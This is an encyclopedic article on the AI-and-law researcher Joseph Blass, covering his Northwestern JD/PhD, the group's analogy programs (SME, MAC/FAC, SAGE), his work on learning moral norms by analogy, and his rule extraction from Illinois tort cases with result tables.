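# Joseph Blass: education, career and work on artificial intelligence and law

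## Education, posts and the Northwestern research group

Joseph Alan Blass is a researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) and law who trained in computer science and law at Northwestern University in Illinois. Blass completed a doctorate there in June 2023, in a programme that combines a PhD with a J.D. (Juris Doctor), the US professional law degree. Blass's earliest publications describe programs that learn moral norms by analogy. Later work is on extracting legal rules from decided court cases, and two law review articles cover discrimination in online job advertising and replacing parts of the courts with computers.

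Researchers in AI and law build computer models of how lawyers argue and judges decide. Blass's models concern the common law, which courts build up case by case, with earlier decisions, called precedents, constraining later ones on the same issue. The models are based on the idea from psychology that people reason about a new situation by matching it to one they already understand, and they use programs that researchers at a Northwestern laboratory wrote to do the same.

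### Degrees and posts

The fullest account of Blass's education is in the acknowledgements to the dissertation, *Extracting and Applying Legal Rules from Precedent Cases* (2023). Blass, then relatively new to computer science, came to Chicago about ten years earlier for a one-year master's programme. Kenneth Forbus, listed in Northwestern Engineering's *Faculty Directory* as Walter P. Murphy Professor of Computer Science, took Blass on as a master's student, then offered Blass a place in the doctoral programme and became the adviser. The dissertation's front matter doesn't list an undergraduate degree.

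Blass's first papers from Forbus's laboratory, the Qualitative Reasoning Group, appeared in 2015. The bibliography page *Joseph A. Blass* lists three papers from that year, all on moral or social norms. It lists twelve computer science publications in total up to 2023, with none between 2018 and 2022. Blass's first law review piece, *Algorithmic Advertising Discrimination*, appeared in the *Northwestern University Law Review* in 2019 as a Note, the usual form for student work in American law reviews. Its author line lists Blass as a J.D.–Ph.D. candidate at the law school and in the engineering school's computer science department.

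By 2022 Blass was a Law and Science Fellow at the same two schools, according to the opening footnote of Blass's *Observing the Effects of Automating the Judicial System with Behavioral Equivalence*, in the *South Carolina Law Review*. The doctorate came a year later, so Blass held this fellowship while still a student.

The dissertation's title page is dated June 2023 and reads "Computer Science and JD/PhD Combined Degree Program". Forbus served on the committee with the law professor Sarah Lawsky, the computer scientist Bryan Pardo and the psychologist Dedre Gentner, whose theory of analogy underlies the group's programs. The Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded the work through its programme on computational cognition and machine intelligence. Blass and Forbus published *Analogical Reasoning, Generalization, and Rule Learning for Common Law Reasoning* (2023) at the main international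 conference on AI and law. The record of posts ends with the doctorate in June 2023.

### The combined programme and the turn to law

Blass was already studying at Northwestern when a fellow student, Scott Cambo, mentioned that the university had a JD/PhD programme. Shari Seidman Diamond, the law professor and social psychologist who directed it, encouraged Blass to apply. In the acknowledgements, Blass writes that law school would not have happened without Diamond, and thanks Forbus for tolerating an unusual path that changed form more than twice and delayed graduation.

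The programme began in 2006 and had 23 students in April 2023, according to The Daily Northwestern's article on the programme (2023). Some 60 to 70 people applied each year, about three enrolled, and 26 had finished since the start. Students usually take two years of graduate courses, spend two years at the law school, and then do research and write the dissertation, according to a brochure from Blass's time there, Northwestern Pritzker School of Law's *JD/PhD* (2019). This takes at least six years. Faculty from both schools supervise the dissertation. The university typically covered tuition and living expenses for six years; Northwestern Pritzker School of Law's *JD-PhD* page now gives the period as seven years. The funding requires graduates to make a good-faith effort to find an academic or research position, according to Northwestern Pritzker School of Law's *Funding* page.

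Northwestern awards the J.D. and the PhD concurrently because the dissertation counts toward both. Under the current rules in the university's *JD-PhD Joint Degree*, a student earns at least 59 credit hours toward the J.D. at the law school, 14 for law-related graduate courses, and another 12 only on finishing the dissertation. By that rule, Blass's J.D. would also date from 2023, though no document gives its date. The Daily Northwestern described another student who was about to receive both degrees at once that spring.

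The 2022 article combines Blass's training in law and computer science by applying to courts a test that computer scientists use to decide whether one system can replace another. Blass credits the idea to discussions with several people and with Northwestern's Science of Law and Computation Reading Group. Two of the people he thanks, the computer scientist Jason Hartline and the law and technology lecturer Daniel Linna, taught a graduate seminar called the Science of Law and Computation in spring 2021. According to Northwestern Engineering's *Exploring the Intersection of Computer Science and Law*, doctoral students in computer science presented papers connecting the two fields and began small studies of their own, including one on a learning theory for common law. The seminar's name and teachers suggest that it was connected to the reading group, though no document shows that Blass took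 part in the seminar.

In his dissertation, Blass presents his legal work as a continuation of MoralDM, the group's model of moral decision-making. He argues that a model of human analogy suits the common law especially well because its lawyers and judges constantly argue and write in analogies.

### Structure mapping

The Qualitative Reasoning Group studies how people and machines reason about quantities, space, time and causes, often without exact numbers. For example, people can predict that a bath will overflow if the tap stays on, without measuring the flow. The group also works on sketch understanding, learning from text and educational software. Much of this work involves analogy. On his faculty page, Kenneth D. Forbus states the hypothesis behind the group's largest system, that analogical processing and qualitative representations are at the core of human cognition.

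Blass works within Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory, which holds that people draw an analogy by aligning the relations in two descriptions, and that shared surface features matter much less. For example, an atom resembles the solar system because small things circle a large one in both, despite their differences in size and temperature. Psychologists have other accounts of analogy, including Keith Holyoak and Paul Thagard's multiconstraint theory, which Blass notes.

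The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) is the program that implements the theory. It takes two cases, each a set of logical statements. The base is the case from which reasoning proceeds, and the target is the case in question. In an invented example, both cases concern battery, the civil wrong of intentionally making harmful or offensive contact with another person. A court has decided Arnold's case but not yet Cole's.

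| Decided case (base) | New case (target) |
|---|---|
| Arnold throws a cup | Cole swings an umbrella |
| The cup strikes Bell | The umbrella strikes Dunn |
| The throw causes the strike | The swing causes the strike |
| Arnold intends the strike | Cole intends the strike |
| | Dunn is holding a cup |
| Because Arnold intended the strike, Arnold is liable to Bell | |

In SME's notation, the second line on the left would be written (strikes cup Bell), with the relation first, followed by its arguments, the things it relates. Four constraints, all from psychological research, govern how such statements can be matched.

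- **One-to-one mapping.** Each entity in one case can match at most one entity in the other. Arnold's cup can match Cole's umbrella or the cup in Dunn's hand, never both.
- **Parallel connectivity.** If two statements match, their arguments must match too, in the same roles. Once "the cup strikes Bell" goes with "the umbrella strikes Dunn", the cup goes with the umbrella and Bell with Dunn.
- **Tiered identicality.** SME prefers to match identical relations, but it accepts different ones where that supports a larger match. "Throws" and "swings" would not align alone. They can align here because each sits inside a matching statement about what caused the strike.
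- **Systematicity.** SME prefers a mapping that aligns a large connected system of relations to one that aligns scattered facts.

The program applies these in three phases. It first collects every local match it can find, without checking whether the matches are compatible. It pairs "strikes" with "strikes", "intends" with "intends" and "causes" with "causes", and proposes the arguments of each pair as further matches. It also pairs Arnold's cup with Dunn's cup, since both are cups.

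SME then combines linked matches into internally consistent groups called kernels. One kernel contains the causal statement, the throw and the swing, the two strikes, and all the people and objects involved. Another contains the intention and the same strikes. The two cups form a small kernel of their own.

In the last phase, SME starts a mapping from the largest kernel and keeps adding the next largest that fits. The kernel about intention fits because it pairs Arnold with Cole and Bell with Dunn, just as the causal one does. The pair of cups does not fit because Arnold's cup is already matched with the umbrella. SME can start again from a leftover kernel, and it returns up to three mappings, each with a similarity score. The mapping built on cause and intention would score much higher than one built on a pair of cups.

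Once it has a mapping, SME projects candidate inferences, which are statements that hold in the base, connect to the aligned part, and have no counterpart yet in the target. The last line of the table is one, and replacing Arnold with Cole and Bell with Dunn turns it into "because Cole intended the strike, Cole is liable to Dunn". If the base also recorded that Arnold paid Bell an award of damages, nothing in Cole's case would match the award, so SME would insert a hypothetical one, a placeholder that logicians call a skolem.

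A candidate inference is only a suggestion. Suppose Cole and Dunn had agreed to fence with umbrellas. Consent would normally defeat the claim, but Arnold's case contains no fact about consent, so SME would align the two cases as before and still propose liability. MoralDM had a partial safeguard, which was to ignore a match if its inference contradicted something already known about the target. That would help Cole only if the facts already ruled out liability. Blass describes analogy over shared structure as more flexible than formal logic but less sound in its inferences.

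### Finding cases and merging them

SME compares two cases after they have been chosen. MAC/FAC, a model of how people retrieve memories, chooses them by searching a library of cases without an index.

The first stage, MAC, reduces every case to a content vector, a list of numbers that records which relations and types of entity the case contains. MAC adjusts each vector for its size. It then scores each stored case by taking the dot product of its vector and the new case's vector, which means multiplying the two numbers for each relation or type and adding up the results. For a new case *p* and a stored case *c*, the score is Σ *pᵢcᵢ*. This is fast, but the vectors don't record who did what to whom, so "Cole strikes Dunn" and "Dunn strikes Cole" have identical vectors. Up to three of the best-scoring cases, if their scores are close enough, go on to the slower stage, FAC, which runs SME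 on each of them to restore the structure that the vectors left out.

A case with the right structure but unfamiliar surface details may therefore never reach SME. This is a success for a model of memory, because people fail in the same way. Experiments that Blass cites found that surface similarity guides what people recall, even though shared relations make the better analogy. Experts do better, partly because they have learned to label whole patterns of relations and can recall them by label. The model suits legal work less well, because lawyers search databases as well as their own memories. Blass lists better retrieval among the tasks for future work.

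Another weakness of a library of single cases is that each case includes details irrelevant to the result. People reason more easily from a schema, an abstract description of what several cases share, and they form better schemas by comparing cases than by studying one closely. The group's program for analogical generalization is SAGE, the Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine. For each new case, SAGE uses MAC/FAC to find the most similar case or existing generalization. If the similarity is high enough, SME aligns the two and SAGE merges them. Otherwise, SAGE stores the new case by itself, and later cases may be merged with it.

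The merged description also keeps some facts that only some of the merged cases share. SAGE gives each fact a probability, the share of the merged cases that contain it, and removes facts that fall below a preset threshold. In a third invented case, Evans deliberately hits Frost with a swung stick. Once SAGE merges this case with the two above, the intended strike has probability 1, the swing 0.67 and the cup as the striking object 0.33. With a threshold of 0.5, SAGE removes the cup but keeps the swing, although it makes no difference to battery whether a defendant swings something or throws it. When SAGE has merged only a few cases, a fact can easily be common by chance.

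The similarity threshold matters just as much. SME's scores for the court cases Blass later collected were too low to guide SAGE's merging, so he had to replace that part of the process in his dissertation.

### The Companion architecture

SME, MAC/FAC and SAGE all need cases in logical form. The group's cognitive architecture, Companion, supplies them by combining these analogy programs with a large knowledge base and a system for understanding language.

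NextKB, the knowledge base Blass used, holds over 18,000 concepts and over 1,000 types of relation, constrained by nearly a million facts. Much of it comes from the freely distributed part of Cyc, a decades-long effort to write down human knowledge in logic. NextKB divides its facts into more than a thousand contexts, called microtheories, so that it can hold statements that would otherwise contradict each other. In Blass's example, Luke Skywalker is a fictional character in the real-world context and a man who lifts objects with his mind in the *Star Wars* context. Both contexts can draw on the same facts about families.

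To turn English into logic, a Companion parses each sentence into a tree, looks up the possible meanings of each word in the knowledge base, selects meanings that are consistent with each other, and works out which phrases refer to the same person or thing. It usually treats an event as an object. The umbrella's blow would become, say, strike1, with separate statements giving its type, who performed it and what it hit. A later sentence about where the blow landed adds a statement about strike1 without changing the others. The system also separates reported speech from fact, which matters in a lawsuit. From "Dunn said that Cole took aim", it records that Dunn said something and stores the content of the remark in a separate context.

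The tools work in a loop. MAC/FAC finds earlier cases that resemble the new one, SME aligns them and generates possible inferences, and SAGE merges cases that are similar enough. The resulting generalization is itself a case, so MAC/FAC can retrieve it and SME can align it with the next case.

This arrangement also addresses an old complaint about analogy programs, that whoever writes the facts by hand can choose words that line up. In the battery example above, both columns use "strikes", "causes" and "intends" because one person wrote them to match. Forbus calls this problem tailorability and says the group works on language partly to reduce it. A general knowledge base and automatic translation from English leave the researcher fewer chances to steer the result, but some remain. The language system works best on English at about the level of elementary school books, so Blass simplified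 the descriptions of the court cases before processing them, which still meant deciding how to word the facts.

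## Teaching machines moral norms by analogy

Blass first applied these tools to morality. In the short thesis proposal *Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning* (2016), Blass argued that programmers cannot write everyone's moral norms into a machine by hand, because norms differ and many people, even with the technical skill, could not state their own precisely enough to encode them. Moral rules also conflict, so a system that reasons only from rules would need another rule for every possible trade-off, or it would be unable to choose when two obligations clashed. A good earlier case avoids this problem because it already contains a decision.

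Moral judgment also depends on common sense. Throwing a rock at someone is worse than throwing a foam ball because rocks hurt, a fact storytellers rarely mention.

Blass therefore planned a Companion that would learn one person's morals through conversation. The user would tell it a story with a moral point. The system would fill in the unstated facts, gather similar stories from other people, and ask the user which ones illustrated the same principle. The rest would serve as near-misses, which help show where the principle stops applying. For each story, the system would predict which actions were right and compare its predictions with the user's labels. It would have mastered a moral domain once the core facts of its generalization stopped changing and its predictions consistently matched the user's labels, whatever the user's morals were.

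### MoralDM before Blass

The plan built on MoralDM, which members of the group had written to reproduce human moral judgments, including those that do not save the most lives. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making* (Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues, 2008) explains it with a dilemma from a psychology experiment. A convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to redirect the convoy. Some psychologists explain such answers by protected values (or sacred values), which are things, such as human life, that people refuse to trade for any benefit. When a protected value is at stake, people care more about the act than the outcome and prefer doing nothing to doing harm.

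MoralDM turned a simplified English version of the dilemma into logic. Its rules detected that diverting the convoy would cause deaths and so violate a protected value. It then scored diversion at 900, for 1,000 people saved minus 100 dead, and inaction at −900. A parameter between 0 and 1 reduced the weight of these numbers as it rose. The protected value raised it from 0 to 1, so MoralDM treated the two outcomes as close. Its rules then selected doing nothing, because that did not violate the protected value. If the outcomes had still counted as far apart, MoralDM would have chosen the option with the higher score, as it did whenever a dilemma involved no protected value.

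At the same time, SME compared the convoy with every dilemma MoralDM had already solved. MoralDM discarded weak matches, and any in which the two outcomes were close in one dilemma and far apart in the other. It then chose the option that most of the remaining cases supported. One of these cases was about a road safety programme that saved 50 lives a year in one area and could have saved 200 in another. MoralDM had left those funds where they were, so the analogy also supported leaving the convoy alone. When the rules and the analogies gave different answers, MoralDM followed the rules. When only one of them produced an answer, it used that.

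MoralDM matched the participants' judgments on all eight dilemmas in one test and on 11 of 12 in another. Using rules alone, it solved only eight of the 12. The rules failed, for example, on a dilemma about Israeli settlements, because none identified land as a protected value for Israelis. MoralDM solved that dilemma by analogy with others, such as one about a nature preserve. The language system could not translate eight of the 12 dilemmas, so Dehghani and colleagues encoded those eight by hand.

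Matching against every solved case guarantees finding the best precedent and takes little computation with a dozen cases. But Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, judged it computationally intractable for a memory of human size, since SME would have to run on every case. They also considered it cognitively implausible, because people often judge a dilemma almost instantly, which they could hardly do by reviewing everything they remember. Dehghani and colleagues had already planned to add MAC/FAC for this reason. However, MAC/FAC first selects cases by surface content, and two dilemmas can look almost identical but have opposite answers.

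### The 2015 experiment

Blass and Forbus tested whether generalizations would solve this problem, using eight dilemmas from a 2007 study by the psychologists Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich. In one, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests, and someone could throw it onto the patio, where it would kill one person. In the paired version, someone could save the nine by throwing one guest onto the bomb. Both acts would sacrifice one person to save nine, but participants generally accepted the first and rejected the second.

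The principle of double effect explains the difference. It permits harm that is a side effect of preventing a greater harm, but forbids harm that is the means of preventing it. The guest on the patio dies as a side effect, while the guest thrown onto the bomb dies as the means of saving the others. The eight dilemmas formed four such pairs, so each dilemma had the same answer as three others and the opposite answer to four, including the nearly identical one it was paired with.

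For each dilemma, Blass and Forbus built a case library from every combination of the other seven, which makes 127 libraries of one to seven cases. They compared three ways of using MAC/FAC against a baseline that ran SME on every case.

| What the program searched | Result with all seven other cases | Trials needing a second retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE generalizations only | All correct | 25% |
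| Generalizations and single cases | All correct | 25% |
| Single cases only | Not all correct | 35% |
| Every case, with SME alone | All correct | Not applicable |

With up to four cases in the library, the retrieval methods did not differ significantly in performance. With five to seven, generalizations alone did significantly better than either single cases or the mixture. Across all trials, generalizations alone performed exactly as well as the exhaustive baseline, which Blass and Forbus treat as the best possible result. They also needed the fewest checks of rejected matches, and that number did not grow with the library. Misleading cases slightly reduced accuracy for the other two methods (a correlation of −0.11 for each) but had no significant effect on generalizations alone.

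In the patio dilemma, for example, the program first uses rules to establish that both choices involve a protected value and that throwing the bomb is an action for which the person is directly responsible. It also establishes that throwing the bomb prevents a worse outcome, and that the one death is not the means of preventing it. The program then searches its library for a precedent.

If the library holds only single cases, the twin looks like a good match because it has the same restaurant, bomb and nine guests. But the recorded justification for the twin's answer includes the fact that the harm is a means of saving the others. That is false in the patio case, so a consistency check should reject the match and send the program to the next one. If the check rejects every case that MAC/FAC returned, the program searches only once more, so several misleading cases can leave it without an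 answer.

The bomb matters less when the program uses generalizations. Some of the dilemmas involve trolleys instead, and once SAGE merges a bomb case with a few of these, the bomb can fall below the probability threshold. The match then depends mainly on the causal structure and the justification. When SME aligns such a generalization with the patio dilemma, it projects the decision to throw, and the program gives the same answer as most participants.

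The perfect score is a narrower result than it seems, because the consistency check allowed the program only to answer correctly or give no answer. Blass and Forbus write that the program followed the principle of double effect without being given it, but hand-written rules had already worked out whether each harm was a means or a side effect, and the justification for every solved case included this fact. SAGE learned to group dilemmas that other parts of the system had already described in the relevant terms.

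Blass and Forbus also edited the dilemmas slightly by hand, for instance to state that passengers die when a trolley hits their bus. They call the results preliminary because all eight dilemmas concern one principle. The many trials recombine the same eight dilemmas, so the significance tests provide little evidence of how the method would do on a new dilemma. Blass and Forbus planned to move on to cultural stories such as Aesop's fables.

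### Analogical chaining

Fables leave far more unsaid than laboratory dilemmas. Blass fills these gaps with analogical chaining, in which the facts inferred from one analogy help to retrieve the next. The program draws on a library of common sense units, small cases that each cover one everyday inference, for example that falling out of bed hurts.

In *Modeling Commonsense Reasoning via Analogical Chaining* (2016), Blass and Forbus tried the method on the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a test of common sense about causes and effects. Each question gives an event and two possible causes or results, one more plausible than the other. In one question, a mother called an ambulance, and the possible causes are that her son lost his cat or that he fell out of his bed.

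MAC/FAC first retrieves a unit about calling an ambulance when a loved one is hurt. SME aligns it with the question, and the program infers that someone the mother loves was hurt. With this fact added, a second search finds a unit about mothers loving their sons, which suggests that the son was hurt. A third search finds the unit about falling out of bed, which supplies a cause. After each step, SME compares both answers with everything inferred so far, and the program accepts an answer once nearly all of the answer's facts have a counterpart.

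The program stores its inferences separately from the facts of the question because any inference may be wrong. In the ambulance question, it also inferred, plausibly, that a rock had hit the victim and, implausibly, that the injury was a loud concert.

The system answered six of seven questions correctly, and each took two or three analogies. It missed the ambulance question because the language system did not work out that "his bed" meant the son's bed. When Blass and Forbus removed the facts about possession, the system found the right answer. Five of the six correct answers used the same unit, about violent impacts causing harm, so a unit can be useful in more than one context.

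Seven questions are too few to show much. Random guessing would get at least six right about one time in 16. Blass and Forbus also chose the questions, six of them about violent impacts, and wrote 32 units with those topics in mind. They included units that supported wrong answers and others that were irrelevant, which makes the test fairer. Still, they edited the causal statements by hand in 19 units and made larger changes to the other 13. This brings back the tailorability problem that the group's language system was meant to reduce.

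Rival programs at the time used statistics about words and attempted the whole test. The three that Blass and Forbus cite scored 63.4%, 65.4% and 70.2%. Blass and Forbus took these modest scores as a sign that text-based methods have an upper limit, since people seldom write common sense down. That argument now looks weaker, because large language models, which learn mostly from text, have since done far better on COPA. Analogical chaining still has the advantage that a person can read each step and see which unit produced a mistake.

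The next two papers addressed the effort of writing units. In *Natural Language Instruction for Analogical Reasoning* (2016), Blass and Forbus had a person teach the system through microstories of one to three sentences in simplified English. Each microstory became a new unit. They extended this method in *Analogical Chaining with Natural Language Instruction for Commonsense Reasoning* (2017), which also covers how to control the chain of inferences, and again tested the system on COPA problems. SAGE merged the microstories into generalizations, as it had merged moral dilemmas. Teaching through microstories makes it easier for non-programmers to add knowledge, but a person still has to identify what knowledge the machine lacks.

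### Whose norms should win

A machine that can learn anyone's morals needs a way to decide whose to follow. In *Legal, Ethical, Customizable Artificial Intelligence*, Blass (2018) puts the law of the user's society first. Where the law doesn't settle a question, the system should follow the user's ethics, not its maker's. Blass compares this to products sold abroad, which must comply with local law as well as the law of the country where they were made. Users disagree, for example, about when it is acceptable to tell a white lie to spare someone's feelings, and Blass argues that a programmer should not decide for them.

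Under this ordering, the machine must follow society's morals only where they have become law. That works well for white lies, but less well for legal conduct that is cruel to people other than the user, who have no say in what the machine learns. It also gives no guidance on what a machine should do when the law is unjust.

Blass addressed the conflict between personal and shared morals in his essay "You, Me, or Us", published in *AI Matters* (volume 3, issue 4, Winter 2018). ACM SIGAI, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery, named it a winner of its student contest on the responsible use of AI. The essay's subtitle frames the problem as one of balance, whereas the conference paper uses a strict ordering.

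Giving priority to the user also means that a teacher with bad norms can pass them on to the system. Later work in Forbus's group shows how hard this is to prevent. Olson and Forbus (2021), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a system that learns from sentences such as "You should not eat in the bathroom." It records how often people do something separately from whether they consider it obligatory, optional or impermissible, because common behaviour such as cheating can still be wrong. It extracted a norm from all 100 sentences that contained one, and wrongly found a norm in 4 of the 135 that did not.

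The system gives every statement about what people should do the same weight, 0.9 out of 1, and leaves the remaining 0.1 uncommitted. It then combines the statements with a standard formula for pooling evidence. If three people teach that an act is obligatory and one teaches that it is forbidden, the system's belief that it is obligatory is about 0.99, however harmful the act is. Olson and Forbus acknowledge that their system cannot reject undesirable norms such as racial stereotypes. They argue that moral norms need a basis beyond local custom, and leave open whether reason, emotion or something else provides it.

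*Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (2023) returns to the problem of bad teachers. It uses moral axioms, starting assumptions that do not depend on testimony, so even a majority of bad teachers cannot override them. But someone has to choose the axioms, which brings back some of the hand-written morality that Blass wanted to minimize and raises the question of whose morality it should be.

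The group's newest work on norms, *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026), draws little on Blass's. It cites him only once, for the 2017 paper on chaining, as an example of commonsense research that used Companion. Its program, SocialBot, uses explicit logical rules instead of analogies to earlier cases to handle instructions that change over time. For example, if Karli forbids sharing her medical records and later allows her husband to know her prescriptions, the permission creates an exception to the ban. If she then repeats the general ban, the exception disappears. Where Karli has said nothing, SocialBot assumes that she would not want the information shared.

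SocialBot responded correctly in all 1,536 artificial dialogues in its test, which covered only one kind of act, sharing a user's likes and dislikes. It follows the wishes of the person whose information might be shared and cannot weigh one person's norms against another's, so it does not resolve the conflict in Blass's essay.

SocialBot's logic is closer to that of another early project, from 2015, in which Blass and Ian Horswill gave virtual characters social norms written in defeasible logic, where a default rule holds until an exception overrides it. By 2018 Blass saw the same pattern of defaults and exceptions in the common law. Judges' decisions, like moral norms, rarely reduce to simple rules, but a series of cases can show where a rule applies and where it does not. In law, Blass could also test a program in a way that private morality did not allow, by comparing the rule it drew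 from a line of precedents with the rule a judge applied in the next real case. He expected legal English to be too complex for the group's language system, and planned to have experts translate the cases it could not handle.

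## Extracting legal rules from precedent cases

### Rules or analogies

Common law courts follow precedent, but legal scholars disagree about how a precedent settles a later case, and Blass surveys their positions. The judge and scholar Richard Posner regards analogy as part of legal rhetoric. In his view, judges decide by established rules or, where the rules give no answer, by weighing policy, and then use analogies to present the result. Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin agree that past outcomes cannot settle new disputes. Any two cases are alike in some respects and different in others, so a judge needs a standard for which similarities count, and in their view that standard determines the outcome.

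Lloyd Weinreb takes the opposite view. He argues that a rule detailed enough to settle a case completely would fit only that case, so any general rule leaves a gap between its terms and the facts. Judges close the gap by comparing the new case directly with an old one, as they constantly do in their opinions. Edward Levi and Cass Sunstein take a middle position, that judges use analogy to find the rule behind earlier cases and then apply it.

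Blass extends this middle position. A lawyer looking for the right precedent reads many cases and remembers the earlier ones while reading the later ones. Blass hypothesizes that comparing these precedents with each other produces a schema of what they share, which the lawyer can apply by analogy or turn into a rule. He builds a program that works this way.

The program had two main kinds of rival. HYPO, Kevin Ashley's program from around 1990, generates arguments from cases. It represents each case as a set of factors, which are labelled fact patterns that favour one side. In a trade secrets dispute, one factor might be that the owner took steps to protect the information. HYPO finds the past case that shares the most factors with the new one and proposes the same outcome. It then generates a counterargument, which points out a difference between the cases or cites another precedent, followed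 by a rebuttal.

John Horty's reason model turns factors into rules with exceptions. Rigoni (2021), in *AA-RM Wrestling*, explains it with an order for widgets. A buyer pays $50 under an oral agreement, but the seller doesn't deliver because rising parts prices mean the order would now cost $10,000 to fill. The court rules for the buyer. If P1 is the agreement and D1 is the hardship, the case supplies a rule, {P1} → buyer wins, and a ranking of reasons, {P1} > {D1}. Later courts must follow the rule if the seller has no reason on their side, or only D1.

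Suppose widgets then become illegal, which adds a new reason, D2. No court has weighed {D1, D2} against P1, so a judge may distinguish the earlier case and rule for the seller. That ruling adds the ranking {D1, D2} > {P1}, and the old rule still governs cases without D2. As courts rank more combinations, they leave later judges less freedom.

Rigoni, who helped develop the reason model, compares it with Katharina Stevens's analogical model, in which a judge's reading of a precedent depends on the case at hand. Stevens's model better explains how a judge chooses among several acceptable readings of an opinion, while the reason model is easier to compute and better explains how a doctrine builds up from many decisions. If each of ten precedents had four readings, an analogical program would have over a million (4¹⁰) possible versions of its library. Rigoni finds neither model decisively better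 and suggests that different judges may reason in different ways.

HYPO and the reason model both require someone to decide in advance which kinds of fact matter. Later programs in the HYPO family can detect factors in a text, but people still write the list of factors. Blass wanted a program to discover the relevant facts by comparing plain descriptions of events.

### The Illinois cases

That required decided cases in logical form. *The Illinois Intentional Tort Qualitative Dataset* (Blass and Forbus, 2022) presents 88 Illinois cases that raise 112 claims in tort, the law of civil wrongs. In eleven opinions, an appeal court gave the outcome for each of two possible versions of the facts, so Blass and Forbus entered each of those opinions as two cases.

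| Claim | Upheld | Rejected | legalBERT | GPT-J, six tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 12 | 5 | 53% | 35% |
| Battery | 30 | 10 | 36% | 50% |
| Trespass | 29 | 14 | 23% | 60% |
| Self-defense | 5 | 7 | 42% | 25% |

The last two columns give baseline scores for ready-made language models. legalBERT, which specializes in legal text, chose among four conclusions. After training on other cases, GPT-J, an open text generator, wrote six continuations of each case and passed if any contained the right conclusion. When self-defense is excluded, legalBERT scored 33% and GPT-J 52%.

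Blass and Forbus simplified the opinions for the group's language system by removing names, dates, prices and facts relevant only to other claims, and by breaking long sentences into short ones. A person then chose among the meanings the system proposed for each word. Blass and Forbus also wrote roughly 200 rules for commonsense inferences to supply facts that judges leave unsaid. For example, the system infers from "the plaintiff climbed to the balcony" that the plaintiff is now on the balcony, which matters in a trespass case.

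The logical descriptions contain facts and outcomes but not the judges' reasons. The language system could not translate sentences that link several facts to a conclusion, but Blass also left the reasons out on principle. A statement that someone trespassed because they entered without permission already contains the rule the program should discover. Judges also misstate their own rules. In Blass's example, an early court finds that a man trespassed because he crossed a neighbour's land without permission and destroyed her begonias. A later court finds a trespass without any damage and explains that the damage to the begonias was irrelevant to the earlier finding.

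### From a parking lot to a rule

In *Trout v. Bank of Belleville*, a motorcyclist rode into a bank's parking lot at night, hit a chain across the exit and died. The simplified text describes this in eight short sentences. The logical version represents the ride into the lot as an event, with separate statements that the plaintiff performed it and that it ended at the lot. The system adds a statement that the plaintiff was in the lot. Blass wrote the final statement by hand, recording the conclusion that the plaintiff trespassed on the lot by driving. The injured side is the alleged wrongdoer here because trespass can be a defense for a landowner.

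The next step is to merge *Trout* with similar cases. SAGE normally merges cases whose SME similarity score is high enough, but SME gives high scores for shared systems of causes and reasons, which these descriptions lack. Even with a threshold as low as 0.1, SAGE would have merged only 3 of the 29 successful trespass claims. At 0.01 it merged more of them, but badly. It paired *Trout* with *Conklin v. Newman*, a dispute over a destroyed fence, partly because someone died in each case.

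Blass therefore replaced the threshold with a test of usefulness, called Conclusion-verified Analogical Schema Induction (CASI). CASI hides the conclusion of the new case, aligns its facts with a stored case, and checks whether the hidden conclusion appears among SME's candidate inferences. If it does, CASI merges the two cases. Otherwise, it tries another alignment or another stored case. For example, *Trout* belongs with a case about someone who paved part of a neighbour's lawn and parked on it. The bank's possession of the lot matches the neighbour's ownership of the lawn, and driving into the lot matches parking on the lawn.

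The program keeps facts that appear in at least 60% of the merged cases and replaces the particular people, places and events with variables. The result is a Horn clause, an if-then rule with a single conclusion. A rule from these two cases alone would run roughly as follows:

*If A possesses land L, a vehicle's journey ends at L, and B is on L, then B trespasses on L by that journey.*

This rule has no condition that B was driving, because the alignment that Blass prints includes no matching statement of who drove. The alignment also pairs blocking the exit with an act of ownership, which would add an irrelevant condition to the rule. More cases should remove such accidental conditions, but only if the program merges the right cases.

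To judge the generalizations, Blass listed in advance the facts that each claim requires. CASI produced nine generalizations for trespass, four of which contained every listed fact. The older method produced five, none of them complete. For assault and battery, the two methods each produced two complete generalizations, out of three and six.

The lists of conditions are incomplete. The trespass list requires an owner, a person or their property on the land, and an act by that person that put them there. It doesn't require a lack of permission, so an invited dinner guest meets every condition. The battery list leaves out intent. Blass used only successful claims as learning examples, and notes that a program could learn about permission from rejected claims.

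### Results on 100 claims

In their 2023 conference paper, Blass and Forbus tested three ways of deciding a new case. Each time, they held out one claim and learned from the others of the same kind.

Pure analogy retrieves the most similar generalization or single case, whether the claim was upheld or rejected, and applies its conclusion to the new case. Analogy to generalizations uses only generalizations of upheld claims and counts the candidate inferences. If the conclusion is the only candidate inference, every other fact in the generalization matches one in the new case, so the program finds liability. Any other inference represents a missing element, so the program rejects the claim, although some versions tolerate one or two. The last method turns the same generalizations into rules and tries them all. When *Trout* is the test case, the program must use them to show that the rider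 trespassed on the lot by driving in.

The table covers the 100 assault, battery and trespass claims, so the first two columns are also percentages. When given six tries, the analogy programs could check each answer against the court's decision and try again, which is impossible in an undecided case. An answer gets partial credit if it identifies the right wrongdoer and either the right action or the right victim or property.

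| Method | One try | Six tries | Upheld claims, one try (of 71) | Rejected claims, one try (of 29) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rules | 47 | – | 23 | 24 |
| Pure analogy | 17 | 46 | 14 | 3 |
| Pure analogy, partial credit | 28 | 72 | 20 | 8 |
| Analogy to generalizations, no extras | 28 | 35 | 2 | 26 |
| One extra | 29 | 47 | 4 | 25 |
| Two extras | 32 | 58 | 11 | 21 |
| No extras, partial credit | 32 | 43 | 6 | 26 |
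| One extra, partial credit | 36 | 58 | 11 | 25 |
| Two extras, partial credit | 41 | 71 | 20 | 21 |
| legalBERT | 33 | – | 23 | 10 |
| GPT-J, no contradictions | 12 | 52 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-J, contradictions allowed | 12 | 61 | 11 | 1 |

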